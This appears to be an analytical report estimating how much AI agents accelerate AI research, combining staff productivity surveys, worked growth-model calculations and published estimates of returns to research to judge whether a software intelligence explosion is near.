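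Success varies greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. They also succeeded at 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Better environments are an important source of recent progress, so weakness at building them matters more than weakness at routine monitoring would.

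People still supply most of the important ideas. When OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers named core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, they credited all of them to people. Some pre-training researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

### From saved time to extra labour

The time a task would have taken without AI is a poor guide to its value. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code repository for Codex. It used three language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then added up the hours for each day a contributor worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of those days, up from 2% a year earlier.

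The earlier figure represents just two of 101 days, but the rise is also clear in comparison with the larger samples from late 2025, when the share was about 1%. Even in 2026, three quarters of days contained less than 12 hours of unassisted work. The estimates are rough, since the highest of the three models' answers was typically 2.5 times the lowest.

Epoch treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or something different. Suppose an engineer spends an hour with an agent making a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. The task went ten times faster, but if the chart was barely worth an hour, the company gained very little. In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) therefore asked about gains in speed and gains in value separately.

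Anthropic's best-known figure leaves this distinction unclear. Staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported about a 4× productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what that could mean. On the strongest reading, Anthropic's AI is as useful to it as having every employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, considers a 4× gain in this sense very unlikely and guesses 1.55×. On a weaker reading, staff would need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, but they would never have attempted much of that work without it.

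OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, agents multiply labour by 1/0.6, or 1.67×. That may be too high, because a team that could choose whom to lose would give up the people it needed least.

Answers to a different question suggest a larger gain. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. If that engineer would have been as useful as the researcher, the newest model more than doubles the researcher's output.

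| Evidence | Implied gain in labour |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview survey | 4× |
| Technical workers, METR survey | 1.4× to 2× |
| OpenAI staff, headcount they would trade | 1.67× |
| Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic | 1.55× |

All four figures are based on people's judgements. The outlier, 4×, comes from the survey with the least clear question. A gain of 1.5× to 2× is more plausible for mid-2026, but that range may already be out of date because agent use has risen so fast since then.

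### A worked example

If AI makes half of all research labour five times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, work that used to take ten hours now takes six, with one hour for the accelerated half and five for the rest. Labour output therefore rises by a factor of 1.67, which is by coincidence the same figure as in OpenAI's survey.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labour output | 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) | 1.67× |
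| Speed of software progress | 1.67^0.5 | 1.29× |
| Speed of capability growth | 0.46 + 0.54 × 1.29 | 1.16× |

The example assumes that researchers spend the time they save on more research with the same mix of tasks. The exponent of 0.5 means that labour and experiment compute matter equally. The example also assumes that experiment compute stays fixed, that software supplies 54% of capability growth, as in the Rosetta Stone paper, and that the part from training compute continues at its old pace. It ignores that ideas tend to become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

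The ECI usually rises 13 points a year, so a 1.16× speed-up adds only about two points a year, too little for a trend test to detect reliably.

| Change to the example | Labour | Software progress | Capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerated half takes no time at all | 2× | 1.41× | 1.22× |
| 90% of labour goes 5× faster | 3.6× | 1.89× | 1.48× |
| Anthropic's 4×, taken literally | 4× | 2× | 1.54× |
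| What it takes to double capability growth | 8.1× | 2.85× | 2× |

Widening the range of tasks that AI can do matters much more than making it faster at the ones it already does. If people still have to do half of the labour at the old speed, capability growth cannot rise by more than 22%. Doubling growth requires AI to take over at least 88% of the labour.

Redwood does a similar calculation with an exponent of 0.55 and a software share of two thirds. A 4× gain in labour then makes software progress 2.15× faster and overall AI progress about 1.75× faster. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range overall progress would be 1.3× to 2.1× faster. Redwood's own guess is a 1.55× gain in labour, which would make overall progress about 1.18× faster.

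These results are hard to reconcile with METR's estimate for Anthropic, which implies that AI alone has made capability growth 1.8× as fast. In the worked example, that would take a 6.2× gain in labour, more than even Anthropic's staff reported in April. The discrepancy is smaller if software now supplies most of Anthropic's progress, which is possible because recent Claude models may have needed little more training compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If software's share is 90%, a 3.6× gain in labour is enough. That is still about twice the more plausible estimates for mid-2026, so either the gain has grown quickly or METR's estimate is too high.

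OpenAI's trend is closer to the example. According to iXBT, OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 1.17 times Epoch AI's, but this is only a loose comparison because the two rates cover different periods and sets of models.

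### AI-designed kernels and chips

AI has made its clearest direct contributions to kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. A computer can check that a new kernel gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs, so an AI system can try thousands of versions without human help.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write programs, tests them automatically, and develops the best ones further. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel for Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The saving is small because this kernel accounts for about 5% of the training time. If efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about three days of normal progress. AlphaEvolve also cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments,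 and this labour saving may matter more than the shorter training time.

AI also helps design chips. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google removed them in an upcoming TPU, its own AI chip. An earlier system, AlphaChip, has arranged components on several generations of TPUs. Such improvements count as gains in hardware price-performance, not software. They help with training only after the company has manufactured and installed the new chips, so this feedback loop is much slower than one through software.

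Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, research can at most double its speed. They expect AI to cause growth spurts, in which the parts it is good at improve quickly until the other parts account for most of the compute used. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI reduces one's use to zero, total compute use falls only by half.

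METR found a similar pattern in an experiment where AI agents and people competed to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The result comes from a single run on one task, but it is a reason not to assume that progress rises in proportion to spending on agents.

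### When experiments set the pace

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked researchers about a scenario with abundant AI labour, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so extra labour would not produce an enormous speed-up.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown considerably, so these data don't settle the matter. The staff survey gives a rough idea of how much compute matters. In a separate question, staff said how much of their compute they would trade for their agents, and the median was 30%. If agents multiply labour by 1.67× and are worth as much as that compute, the exponent on labour is about 0.4, slightly lower than in the worked example.

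With a fixed exponent, extra labour always helps. But labour and compute may be complements, like cooks and ovens, so that more of one helps less and less without more of the other. In the last column of the table, research output is the harmonic mean of labour and compute, both measured relative to today, so it can't exceed twice today's level unless compute grows.

| Increase in labour, same compute | Exponent of 0.5 | Complements |
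|---|---|---|
| 1.67× | 1.29× | 1.25× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 10× | 2.0× |

The choice has little effect on estimates of today's gains but a very large effect on forecasts of full automation. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace experiment compute, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute. That experiment would cost less with AI labour than with people, but a lab would still have to accept slower research in some teams.

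### Dividing research among many workers

More labour also helps less if the workers repeat one another's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many cars, and a second identical car is as useful as the first. Making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing, so twice as many researchers may produce much less than twice as much progress, even if AI does all the work.

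Economists often model this duplication of work with another exponent. If it is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only 1.6×, and ten times as many speed it up 5×. Making each researcher ten times faster would be more useful than hiring ten times as many, because a single researcher does not duplicate work. OpenAI's 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher are mostly like adding researchers rather than making each one faster, since more than two thirds of its researchers ran at least four agents at once.

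Recent experiments show AI agents duplicating work. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a team of agents improved a program that reads XML files. When the experimenters did not assign tasks, three agents independently wrote code for the same missing feature, and none of the three versions raised the score.

Coordination can recover some of the loss. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways for four agents to write faster GPU kernels. Sharing what they had learned beat working separately in five of the seven cases where the agents produced working code. Combining sharing with specialised roles beat working separately in all seven, and the finished kernels took 18% less time to run on average. These are small, well-defined tasks with a clear score. Dividing up a search for new ideas is harder because nobody knows in advance which directions will overlap.

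### Returns to research

The worked example treats AI's contribution as a one-time speed-up. It could instead feed on itself. More efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. The usual growth model combines research labour and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort, and relates it to efficiency:

efficiency = constant × (cumulative research effort)^r

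Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, where r is called the returns to research. Efficiency therefore doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. If r is 1, each doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much work as the last, but twice as many AIs are doing it, so each doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress keeps accelerating, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, the doublings get longer and the acceleration fades.

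Tadepalli collects published estimates of r. The last column follows from the formula.

| Evidence | r | Range | Each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 13% longer |
| Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 5% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 16% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 46% shorter |

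Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both measured in logarithms. Any error in the measured rate of software progress therefore produces the same percentage error in r. The next table assumes that research effort grows 2.4× a year, roughly the growth in staff at the leading labs.

| Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|
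| 1.5× (small training runs) | 0.5 |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.3 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess, 2026) | 2.6 |

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that many estimates of r rely on the 3× rate and expects that correcting it to 10× would raise them several-fold. With research effort unchanged, the correction raises r by a factor of 2.1. But the faster rate may be recent, and research effort has probably grown faster in the same period, which would bring r back down.

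Ho also gives a reason why r could be too high. If much of the measured gain came from methods that save more compute in larger runs, then part of the gain that the formula attributes to research came from growing training compute. AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute could not rely on that part. The first row of the table shows how much this could matter, since its rate of 1.5× a year is about what Gundlach's team found without the gains from scale. Overall, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he used to, but he doesn't rule it out.

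Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Capabilities would stop improving once algorithms reached that limit, however many researchers were working on them. But they add that AI researchers short of compute might look for methods that suit small runs.

Estimates based on past returns may also understate what AI can find. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Jakub Pachocki's warning that many fundamental advances in pre-training could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027. He argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI could find many of them at once, as it did in mathematics.

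### How much better AI would have to make research

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so we can't determine from r alone whether progress is about to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from greater efficiency. If the product is above 1, each improvement in AI leads to a larger one, even with no growth in staff or compute.

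They take r to be 1, with both efficiency and research effort tripling each year. They estimate from a regression across models that capability rises by 6.5 ECI points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute or efficiency. The product then exceeds 1 if a model one point better on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For comparison, they take the 4× productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% per point, so they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Even the 9% is probably too high. It falls to 3% with Redwood's 1.55× instead of 4×, and staff productivity is only one part of research effort, along with compute.

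The 6.5 probably includes some of the effect of better methods, since the slope within the Llama families is only about 4 points. Correcting it hardly changes the result, however, because a lower slope also implies faster efficiency gains. The threshold simplifies to a ratio in which the slope cancels out:

required gain per ECI point = yearly growth in log research effort / ECI points per year from software

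If research effort triples and software adds 7 points a year, the threshold is 1.10 / 7, or about 16%. If software supplied all 13 points the frontier gained each year, the threshold would be 8.5%, which the 9% would just exceed. Combining a 10× efficiency gain with the slope of 6.5 would lower the threshold to 7%, but it would also mean that software adds 15 points a year, more than the frontier's total gain.

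An average over 16 points would also not show a recent rise. If staff had gained nothing from the first eight points and the whole 4× from the last eight, the current figure would be 17% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been increasing. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than 3× a year, which would raise the threshold.

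Better models also bring in revenue, which buys more chips for training and experiments. This loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop alone is too weak to do so. Cunningham and colleagues expect the revenue loop to be slower and leave it out of their calibration. They also warn that if progress accelerates, AI might improve quickly at coding, maths and other checkable work but much more slowly elsewhere.

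### More capable researchers and more of them

Tadepalli objects to treating AI research labour as one quantity, because that implies enough first-year students could replace any leading scientist. The alternative model separates capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, which is how much of that work a given amount of compute can do.

An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less compute, but the tasks that need people still limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same total amount of AI labour, running on the same chips, across more tasks.

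Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5× a year and research staff about 2.4×, which gives the r of 1.07 in the table above. This is so close to 1 that small changes in the estimates would reverse the conclusion. Tadepalli's measure of research inputs leaves out experiment compute. If that compute grew 3.3× a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, and counted as much as staff, r would fall to about 0.9.

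Capability looks less likely to be the obstacle. Its estimated returns are 3.45, against the same threshold of 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so capability could still fall short. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli infers the share of tasks that AI can do from METR's time horizons and from how long METR's test tasks take people. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

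The weak point is using test tasks to represent real research. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest. METR's longest time horizon for public models is 27 hours at a 50% success rate, but OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The gap is roughly tenfold, though real tasks are often vaguer than test tasks, and researchers may stop an agent that would eventually have succeeded.

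A constant gap would not affect Tadepalli's result, which depends on how fast the horizon grows rather than on its length. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon at least doubled in seven months. If it only doubled in that time, the capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 2.1, still above the threshold. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts predicted.
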